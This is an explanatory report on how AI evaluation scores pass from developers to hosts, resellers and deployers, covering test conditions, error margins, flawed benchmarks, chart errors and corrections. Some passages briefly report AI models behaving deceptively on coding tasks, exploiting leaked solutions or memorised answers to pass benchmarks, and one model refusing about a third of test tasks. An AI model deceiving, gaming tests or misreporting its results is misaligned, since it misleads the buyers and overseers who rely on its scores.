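# Disclosing AI Model Evaluation Results to Resellers and Downstream Deployers

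## Who passes evaluation results to whom, and what a result contains

Companies that train artificial intelligence models test them and publish the scores. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as how many programming problems it solves, and others measure how it responds to requests for help with something dangerous. Many organisations that use a model buy access from a cloud provider, a reseller or a software vendor, and never deal with the company that ran the tests. They also get the scores from these sellers, often as a single number. Disclosing results to resellers and downstream deployers therefore raises the questions of what the developer should tell them, whether a score still describes the product the final customer uses, and who is responsible when a score is misleading.

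In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the relationships between about 9,700 organisations involved in AI. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and they call the recipient downstream. Since the same firm can supply one partner and buy from another, they treat the whole as a network, though "chain" is still a convenient word for any one path through it. Their documents are news articles, press releases and company blogs, so the map leaves out private deals, through which much test information is presumably shared.

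### The parties

The developer, such as OpenAI, trains the model and is the first to publish its evaluation results. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an endpoint, the network address to which a customer's software sends requests. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI's models as Azure OpenAI. An integrator, which EU law calls a downstream provider, builds the model into its own product. According to Microsoft, Shift Technology, which sells claims software to insurers, uses Azure OpenAI in its work on insurance documents. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product. Shift Technology says the insurer AXA Switzerland uses its claims-handling product, Shift Claims.

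A reseller sells access to a model or product that it did not train and may not run. In July 2026 Carahsoft (2026), which supplies technology to US public bodies, announced that it would distribute the models of the Toronto developer Cohere to government agencies through its reseller partners. An agency that buys this way may have two companies between itself and the people who tested the model. Buying through resellers is common in US government purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA) lists offers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and tells agencies to "Contact reseller" for each one. Integrators have more choice because they can get a model from a public hub, a host or the developer, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out. One integrator may therefore work from the developer's own test report while another sees only what a host has chosen to repeat.

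Companies often hold several of these roles. According to Microsoft's *From bottlenecks to breakthroughs* (2026), the insurer Generali France has built more than 50 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) on Microsoft's tools, which makes it both an integrator and a deployer. Microsoft hosts models from Mistral, Meta, Cohere and others in the same catalogue as models it trained itself. It also tests and ranks models in that catalogue, so it publishes scores for products that compete with its own.

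*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know the limits and usual failures of their models but not how customers use them. Deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Sharing test results can help close this gap in knowledge, but recipients usually cannot repeat the tests, and the testers cannot judge whether the tests resemble the recipients' work.

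### The documents that carry results

Most of the detail is in the system card, a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and the protections around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A model card is older and shorter, usually a page or two on what a model is for and how it performs. Developers revise these documents after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 and changed it six days later, partly to say more about the limits of its alignment tests. The company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A reseller that had summarised the original version would have passed on a less complete account of those limits.

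A buyer is likely to look next at the host's catalogue page, where the figures may not be the developer's. For its Foundry catalogue, Microsoft downloads public test datasets, builds the prompts, collects each model's answers and computes the scores itself. A buyer who reads both the system card and the catalogue can therefore find two different scores for the same model, both reported honestly. Independent testers add a third. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with margins of error and lists the settings used, which were Anthropic as the provider, a limit of 128,000 output tokens (word fragments) and maximum effort. Developers also pass on other people's results. For its comparison table, Anthropic generally takes rivals' figures from the rivals' system cards or from public leaderboards.

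Sales decks and brochures leave out the most detail about evaluation results. Shift Technology lists "99% accuracy in claims assessment" among the results that early adopters of Shift Claims report. Elsewhere on its site, the company attributes that figure, along with the same percentages for losses, speed and automation, to one insurer, AXA Switzerland. Neither sentence gives the number of claims or explains who decided that an assessment was correct. The figure may well be sound, but a second insurer could not tell from it what to expect on its own claims.

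Buyers send procurement questionnaires to sellers. The American Civil Liberties Union sends its *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) to vendors when a product contains generative AI that the buyer cannot switch off. It covers security, privacy, copyright, bias, transparency and environmental impact. ThinkTech's *AI Vendor Due Diligence* tells buyers to ask whether anyone has evaluated the model on benchmarks relevant to their use, and to request the results, because generic scores may not reflect performance on their tasks. An integrator can supply those results only if it has run such a test or received the results from someone upstream.

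### The parts of a result

Public reports usually reduce a result to a model, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hides what the score measures. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. That score is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of a 500-problem selection, in the version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports.

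An evaluation result, properly speaking, is the figure together with the conditions that produced it. Anthropic comes close to a full set in its report on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of engineering and scientific work at a computer's command line:

| Part | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Task set | 66 tasks, version 4.0 |
| Model version | Final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Prompt and scaffold | Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, in "bare" mode |
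| Reasoning effort | Maximum |
| Tools | A command line inside an isolated environment |
| Attempts | 15 per task for Fable 5.1, 10 for Mythos 5.1, averaged |
| Grader | No description |
| Score | 55.8% for Fable 5.1, 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points |

Any of the conditions can change the score even when the model and benchmark names stay the same. For example, Microsoft's task set is a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, while another tester may use the full test.

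Identifying the model version is harder than it sounds. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training. Fable has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, which is the most likely reason for the 5.1-point gap between them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the next release kept this arrangement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, refused about 35% of tasks on a test called Agents' Last Exam and switched to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. The evaluators ended up comparing Fable 5 with other models in two ways, once on only the tasks it had handled alone and once with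 the mixed tasks included.

The prompt is the text the model receives, including any solved examples before the question. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps during a task. The software used to run the test also affects the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they used different programs to run it.

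Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort generally costs more and does not always raise the score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it more often made small changes outside the files it was supposed to edit, which the benchmark counts as failures. Tools are the search engines, calculators or code interpreters that the model may use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic reports 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

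A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the tester combines them. An average over fifteen attempts measures how reliable a model is, while counting a task as solved if any of the fifteen succeeds is more lenient. The grader that decides what counts as success can be a program that looks for an exact match, a set of software tests, or another model with a marking scheme. Graders make mistakes. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Anthropic found that hidden tests had failed solutions it considered equally valid or better. Anthropic was judging its own model's results, but a percentage alone cannot show possible grading errors like these.

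A score needs a note on whether higher or lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is a good result on a test of toxic output and a poor one on a test of programming. The standard error describes how far a score would typically shift by chance if someone ran the test again.

Few published results come with all this. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of their entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom check it against a second figure. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries included 0.0% of those settings and the outsiders' entries included 16.6%. The zero probably understates what developers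 disclose, since the audit uses structured records and Anthropic, for one, describes several of its settings in the prose of its card. Still, a host or reseller that collects results by machine will tend to get the same incomplete records.

### Capability results and safety results

Capability results record how well a model performs tasks, and safety results record how often it does harm or how well it resists attempts to make it do harm. In Microsoft's catalogue, a higher quality index is better, but a lower attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is better. Microsoft also treats higher accuracy on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction as worse for safety, even though accuracy looks like a capability score. Safety results also depend on which safeguards were active, a factor that barely affects many capability tests. Microsoft turns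 its content filters off when measuring the attack success rate but leaves its default filters on for the weapons-knowledge test, though those filters do not target that kind of knowledge. A buyer comparing two safety figures may therefore be comparing results with filters off to results with filters on.

### An invented example

Later sections return to this fictional case. A developer tests its new Model M on a public benchmark of 500 tasks. M solves 410 of them, or 82%, at the highest reasoning effort and with tools. A rival developer reports 395 of 500, or 79%, for its own model. M's developer also publishes two safety figures. Harmful requests succeed 6% of the time against the model alone, and 0.5% of the time with its filter on, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The developer doesn't give the number of attempts or a margin of error.

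A host adds M to its catalogue, copies the 82% and the benchmark's name onto M's page, and serves the model on cheaper settings than the developer used in the test. An integrator uses the host's endpoint to build a tool that reads insurance claims and recommends whether to pay them. The integrator's brochure describes the tool as "82% accurate". An insurer reads the brochure, takes this to mean the tool gets about four in five claims right, and signs a contract.

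The developer did count 410 solved tasks, the host copied the number correctly, and the integrator can cite a published source for it. Every statement along the chain may therefore be accurate, even though nobody has checked the tool on an insurance claim.

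## Accuracy: what a reported score claims and how far it can be trusted

The insurer in the invented example drew the wrong conclusion from a correct score. This is an easy mistake because one score can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The run claim, the narrowest, is that Model M solved 410 of 500 tasks on a certain day under certain conditions. Anyone with the log of the run can check it. The similar-tasks claim is that M would also score about 82% on other tasks of the same kind that the benchmark's makers could have included. This is a statistical estimate that improves with more tasks. The skill claim is that M is good at the work the benchmark stands for, such as software engineering. Adding tasks does little to support this claim if they do not resemble the work, if the grading rewards the wrong things, or if the answers were in the model's training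 data.

M's 82% is true as a run claim. The integrator's "82% accurate" is an untested skill claim about insurance.

*New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean. Generalized accuracy corresponds to the similar-tasks claim. Benchmark accuracy goes a little beyond the run claim, since it is what the model would average over many runs on the same questions. Neither establishes the skill claim, because a model could do well on all possible multiple-choice chemistry questions and still be a poor laboratory assistant.

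### The margin of error on one score

When a model either passes or fails each task, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of tasks. For Model M, p is 0.82 and n is 500:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = √0.000295 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

Statisticians usually give a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because a range built this way contains the true value about 95% of the time. M's score is therefore 82% plus or minus 3.4 points, or roughly 79% to 85%. The rival's 79% is close to the bottom of that range, but deciding whether the two models really differ takes a separate calculation.

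Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under a square root. If the insurer tried the tool on 50 of its own past claims and it got 41 right, the score would again be 82%, but with a margin of about 11 points. The insurer would still learn more from this score than from the more precise one in the brochure, because the tool would have been tested on the kind of claims the insurer handles.

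The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. M's developer reports that 0.5% of harmful requests succeed with the filter on, but not how many requests it tried. If it tried 200, one got through. The formula then gives a range that extends below zero, which is impossible. An exact calculation for one success in 200 puts the upper end at nearly 3%, more than five times the published rate.

It is also easy to misread what the 3.4 points describe. Suppose M always solves the same 410 tasks and always fails the other 90. A second run would give exactly 82% again, so the margin would describe only the luck involved in choosing those 500 tasks over 500 similar ones. Now suppose M has an 82% chance on every task. A second run on the same tasks would then typically differ from M's long-run average by about 1.7 points. In symbols, if pᵢ is M's chance of solving task i,

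p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right measures inconsistency on the same task, and the second measures differences between tasks. A single attempt at each task gives only their sum, so a tester needs repeated attempts to separate them. NIST did this for two parts of a reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. A buyer who sees only the two averages would think the models equally dependable on both.

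The same point applies to margins that developers already publish. Anthropic's 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 came from 66 tasks with 15 attempts at each. Treating all 990 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which matches the lower end of the range Anthropic reports. That figure is reasonable for those 66 tasks. For performance on similar tasks, the standard error could be as high as 6.1 points, because repeating a task gives less information about other tasks than trying a new one. The true value depends on how consistent the model was on each task, which can't be determined from the score and its margin.

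Some errors fall outside the formula altogether:

- **Faults that affect a whole run.** An overloaded server or a short time limit can fail many tasks at once. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, could fail depending on the operating system or the version of Python.
- **Related questions.** If M's 500 tasks came in 100 groups of five, and M always solved or failed a whole group together, the test would contain only 100 independent pieces of evidence. The margin would rise from 3.4 points to 7.5.
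- **Grader error.** If the grader had wrongly passed 20 of M's solutions, the correct score would be 390 of 500, or 78%, which is below the range the formula gives.

Changing the grader can change a published score. According to the software vendor Vellum, Anthropic restated the score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Humanity's Last Exam after updating the model that grades the answers. Sonnet 4.6 had not changed. The formula also does not account for a developer publishing only its best run.

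NIST recommends that evaluators say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. It finds that the simple formula gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. Using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that this method can narrow the margins for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. Few resellers will fit such a model, but they could reasonably ask how many tasks the evaluation used, how many attempts were made at each, and whether the margin covers new tasks or only the ones tested.

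None of this is binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a companion draft until 31 March 2026, and describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge". A comment on that draft from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient goal. It also points to a gap between AI agents' benchmark results and what happens when organisations deploy them, which better error bars would not close.

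### When the benchmark is at fault: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a score can accurately report a test run but misstate the model's skill. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes all of the task's hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and removed those they thought unfair. Developers then routinely reported scores on it in their launch announcements.

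OpenAI stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | What goes wrong |
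|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | Tests demand a detail that the task does not mention |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | Tests check for extra features that the task does not mention |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original code change solved three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

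OpenAI audited tasks that had already given a strong model trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in the faulty tasks.

These faults make models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found contamination, which makes models look better because they have seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked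 them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, then reviewed the examples it published by hand.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points that added to their scores. A particular model's score could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of its programming skill.

Later scores make it more likely that memory is part of the explanation. In June 2026 the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) listed a score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5, which it marked as self-reported. If that run used all 500 tasks, Fable 5 failed about 23 of them, so it passed at least about 59 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. A very capable model might guess some of the hidden requirements, but it might also remember them. GPT-5.2 seems to have done so on one task, where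 its written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the unstated feature.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after its July 2026 audit found about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Ganhotra adds that OpenAI did not publish the task-by-task labels from either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks.

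### What to do with scores already in circulation

By the time OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, scores on the benchmark were in sales decks, executive briefings and companies' AI adoption plans. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI, which published the benchmark, has disowned it.

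Deleting every such score would go too far, because the runs took place and system cards should keep a record of them. OpenAI also limited its criticism to the strongest models at their current level, so a gap between an old model at 20% and a newer one at 70% probably still reflects a real difference. A catalogue can follow the research organisation Epoch AI, which still lists the benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels it "Flawed" and explains that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

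A brochure is different because it uses the score to persuade someone that a product can do a job. Integrators should remove a retired score from sales material and ideally replace it with the result of a test on the customer's kind of work. Replacing it with a score on the next public benchmark is risky. A vendor that moved to SWE-bench Pro in February on OpenAI's advice would have had to change its brochure again in July.

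Ganhotra proposes publishing every leaderboard with an audit trail that would stay with the score and record what reviewers removed, any unstated test requirements and what the testers did to limit leaks. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would give both scores. Developers already disclose some of this. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a warning about memorisation, and Anthropic put a similar warning in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. These warnings do little for a buyer who sees only the score on a reseller's slide.

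### Errors in launch charts

A chart can mislead even when the evaluation behind it was sound. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes errors in the charts from OpenAI's August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5. In one chart, the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. A reseller could have avoided repeating this error by typing out the percentages instead of pasting the image into a slide.

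Another chart compared how often models behaved deceptively on coding tasks. It gave GPT-5's rate as 50.0% and the older model o3's as 47.4%, but drew a shorter bar for GPT-5. The 50.0% figure was also wrong. According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI's GPT-5 launch hit by chart controversy, Altman apologises*, OpenAI's revised post gives the rate as 16.5%. A reseller who ignored the bars and copied the printed figure would still have passed on a false one. The same article calls GPT-5's 50% "slightly better" than 47.4%, although a lower rate of deception is better.

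The criticism of Anthropic's charts for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 was milder. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, the commentator Zvi did not dispute the model's FrontierCode scores, but wrote that the scale of a graph showing them "makes this look more dramatic than it is". Like Fable 5.1, Opus 5 lost marks on that benchmark at higher effort for doing unrequested work.

A copied chart can also lose its footnotes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beat all others on Frontier-Bench. A footnote to the chart explains that the scores are averages of five attempts per task from an internal run, and that Opus 4.8 took over whenever safety filters blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. If a reseller reproduces the chart without the footnote, its customers can't tell that Opus 4.8 may have done some of the work.

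### Correcting a figure that others have copied

Anthropic corrected a chart of Claude Sonnet 5's results on BrowseComp, a web search test, on the day it launched the model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, dated 30 June 2026, the first chart used a simpler method that understated the model's performance. The new chart uses the system card's method, with a budget of 10 million tokens. Anthropic also sent the corrected chart to The Decoder, which added a dated update above its original story, *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

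The software developer Schmalbach, in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, thought this inadequate and wanted Anthropic to publish both charts, the data behind each and the exact difference in method. His suspicion that Anthropic changed the chart to improve its marketing is hard to test, but his request is sound. The cost axis had grown from about $10 to $50, and without the old data a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from letting the model spend more.

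The Sonnet 5 correction and the GPT-5 deception correction both made the developer's model look better, so each company had a commercial reason to publicise the change. A correction that lowers a score would be a harder test of whether a developer publicises its errors.

Suppose M's developer discovers the 20 wrongly passed solutions and cuts the score to 78%. It should add a dated note to the system card giving the old figure, the new one and the reason. It should also write to every host and integrator it supplies, and to any outside publication it knows has printed the 82%. It probably doesn't know the insurer exists. The host has to correct its catalogue page and tell its own customers, including the integrator. The integrator has to correct the brochure and write to the insurer, which signed a contract after reading it. Each company can notify only the customers it knows about, so customers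 further down the chain may not hear of the correction if one company fails to pass it on.

Corrections to test conditions also need to be passed on. Six days after the date on its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic revised the card to replace "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one section. A host still quoting the original condition would be misdescribing the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, with scores on a partly private set. It also corrected its account of the training data, which had included the public test questions. Anyone who kept the first chart has scores from a test where the model may already have seen many of the puzzles.

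Old scores can stay in circulation after they are corrected or their benchmark is retired. Recorded video is hard to edit, and Futurism's *Off the Charts* notes that the faulty GPT-5 charts remained in the livestream after OpenAI had fixed its blog post. Printed brochures and saved slides don't update when the original page changes. A company that copied a figure may also prefer the old number if it was higher. Nobody has the authority to recall scores on a retired benchmark. OpenAI could not make other developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified when it did, and new scores on it were still appearing four months later.

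Anyone using a copied figure could check it if it came with a date, a model version and a link to the developer's changelog. The insurer's brochure gives only "82% accurate", so the insurer would not know where to look for a correction.

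## Comparability: when two scores can be set side by side

Suppose the integrator in the invented example chose Model M because it scored 82% and the rival scored 79%. That could be a mistake even though both figures are correct.

Two scores are comparable if differences in the test conditions could not explain the gap between them. Comparability therefore depends on the size of the gap. A prompt change that can move a score by three points could account for all of M's lead, but not for a 30-point lead.

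Two runs under identical conditions are fully comparable, but the gap between their scores may still be due to chance. To show that M is better, its developer needs both comparable conditions and a gap too large to be due to chance.

### Conditions that move a score

A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which gives its authors' own views, describes the choices a tester makes. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Although the questions and answers are fixed, four common programs for running it use different prompts, and their default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the answers, ranges from 0 to 1.

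In one study, OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss was run on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The six-point range amounts to about 12 of the 198 questions, and a single score near 77% already has a standard error of 3 points. Repeated runs with the same settings varied by a similar amount. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range without this caveat, so its readers would probably attribute to the settings a difference that may be due to chance. The study also found that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs. A difference in prompt is therefore usually a minor concern when comparing current reasoning models on simple question sets.

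Agentic tests, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools, are much more sensitive to the test setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by up to 15%. The Decoder reads these as percentage points and describes a chart showing the two models' scores ranging from about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. Epoch AI adds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so changing the scaffold can change the gap between two models as well as raise or lower both scores. If two testers used different scaffolds, a ten-point gap on such a benchmark could come entirely from the scaffolds.

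The set of tasks can differ too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would solve, a range wider than M's lead over its rival.

Faults in the test environment can also raise a model's score. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer found that the environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later changes, and that the model had read existing solutions there.

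Some benchmarks use a second model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it grades the answers. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it plays the customer. The choice of second model can affect scores considerably, so two τ-bench scores may differ because one tested model had an easier customer.

A model's score can also depend on the format testers use to send it requests. Most providers accept a standard format called Chat Completions, which lets testers run many models with the same code. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses format instead. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, but a 23-point difference is large enough to take seriously. The company hosting the model can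 also affect its score, especially for models that anyone may download and serve.

Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. Princeton's *Provider* table for Google's models separates an "original" and a "clean" version of τ-bench's airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original and 71.8% on the clean version. Its successor, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scores 58.8% on the original. A reseller who dropped the version labels could show the older model 13 points ahead of the newer one, although it is 6 points behind on the original version.

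### Whether a three-point gap is real

Now suppose that M and its rival ran under the same conditions, with one attempt per task. M's 82% has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the rival's 79% has one of 1.8. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(1.7² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points.

The gap is therefore 3 points plus or minus 4.9, or about −2 to +8. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 23% of the time, so the two scores do not show that M is better. At these scores, a 3-point gap would need about 1,340 tasks to pass the usual 95% threshold.

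Two scores can differ by more than chance readily explains even when their ranges overlap, so readers who check for overlap are using too strict a test. For example, a rival at 76.5% would have a range reaching up to 80.2%, which overlaps M's range of 78.6% to 85.4%. But the gap between the two scores would be 5.5 points, which is larger than the 5.0-point margin on that gap.

The calculation above also wastes information. It treats M and the rival as if each had faced its own random draw of tasks, when both faced the same 500. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are too hard for either, and these say nothing about which model is better. A paired comparison looks at the tasks that only one of them solved. Let b be the number that only M solved and c the number that only the rival solved. Since M solved 410 and the rival 395, b − c must be 15. The standard error of the gap is then

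√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of tasks. The fewer tasks the models disagree on, the smaller this is. Here are two ways in which the same pair of scores could have arisen:

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 390 | 350 |
| Only M solves | 20 | 60 |
| Only the rival solves | 5 | 45 |
| Neither solves | 85 | 45 |
| M's lead | 3 points | 3 points |
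| Standard error of the lead | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| 95% range for the lead | 1.1 to 4.9 points | −1.0 to 7.0 points |

In the first case, there is good evidence that M is better. M won 20 of the 25 tasks on which the models disagreed. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. In the second case, M won 60 of 105, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 17% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

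The headline figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. The comparison needs a list of the tasks each model solved, and a developer that has run the benchmark already has that list for its own model. Publishing it would take little effort and would let anyone with a list for another model make the comparison. If one tester had skipped 23 tasks, the comparison could use the 477 that both had run.

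Pairing reduces only random error. If M had tools and the rival did not, a paired test would still measure the combined effect of the model and the tools, but more precisely than an unpaired test. The difference could then be statistically significant even if it came entirely from the tools.

### The launch table

The usual launch table sets a developer's own results beside figures that it has often copied from its rivals.

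There is a reasonable case for copying a rival's published score. The rival knows how to run its own model and wants a high score, so its figure is probably close to the best it could get. A developer who re-ran the model might do it badly, by accident or on purpose, and would be accused of handicapping a competitor.

The drawback is that each column may come from a different set-up. M's developer knows that M ran at the highest reasoning effort with tools, but it knows only what the rival chose to publish about its 79%. The rival may have run without tools, which added about 4 points to Claude Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam. A gain of that size would put the rival ahead of M. Or the rival's figure may be an average of ten attempts per task, while M's is a single run that happened to go well. The ranking can be wrong even if neither developer chose its settings to flatter its model.

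Such a table shows what each developer reports about its own model, and it can support a ranking when the gap between scores is much larger than any plausible difference in set-up. For smaller gaps, the developer should mark who ran each test and give the scaffold, effort and tools, with "not stated" where the rival did not disclose them. An intermediary that copies the table should copy those notes too. If there are none, it would do better to quote only the score for the model it sells.

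### One tester, one set-up

Mixed set-ups disappear if one organisation runs every model itself. The three largest cloud hosts differ in how far they do this.

Microsoft's quality index for the models it ranks in its Foundry catalogue is the average of a model's scores on eight datasets, on a scale from zero to one. Each dataset seems to count equally, so a gain of 0.08 on one dataset alone raises the index by only 0.01. Most prompts include several solved examples, which Microsoft draws from a part of the data it does not use for testing. For most datasets, an answer scores only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a correct answer in different words can be marked wrong.

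The catalogue uses the same method throughout, so its scores are more comparable with each other than the entries in a launch table, but they are not comparable with the developers' own scores. Microsoft warns that results can change with the prompt and the number of solved examples. It also doesn't state the reasoning effort in its description of the method, which matters for most current models.

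Even under a common set-up, different models can lead on different measures. Visual Studio Magazine's *Shortly After Debut, GPT-5.3-Codex Dominates Microsoft Foundry AI Model Leaderboard* (March 2026) listed GPT-5 Pro as the leader for safety, GPT-5 Nano for cost and GPT-OSS-120B for throughput. The older GPT-5.2-Codex led the reasoning ranking with a score of 0.95. A reseller who advertises a model as "number one on Foundry" needs to name the ranking and the date.

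Amazon Web Services (AWS) mostly leaves performance figures to model developers. In its Bedrock catalogue, the Nova 2 Lite entry in AWS's *Amazon* lists dates, limits, regions and features but no benchmark scores, and links to a separate document about the model's performance. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* likewise links to Anthropic's own document. A buyer who uses these links to compare two models on Bedrock is again comparing two developers' self-reported results.

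The catalogue does compare models in words. AWS's *Anthropic* calls Claude Sonnet 5.5 "a clear leap forward from Sonnet 5" on coding and knowledge work. Such a claim needs a benchmark and set-up behind it as much as a percentage does, and is harder to check without them.

According to an automatic transcript published by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS staff recommended that customers use Artificial Analysis, a third party, to draw up a shortlist of models, then test those models on about 100 cases from their own work. Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock* comparison includes the effort setting in the model's name, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)". This is a good habit for anyone who repeats a score, because the setting is less likely to be dropped when it is part of the name.

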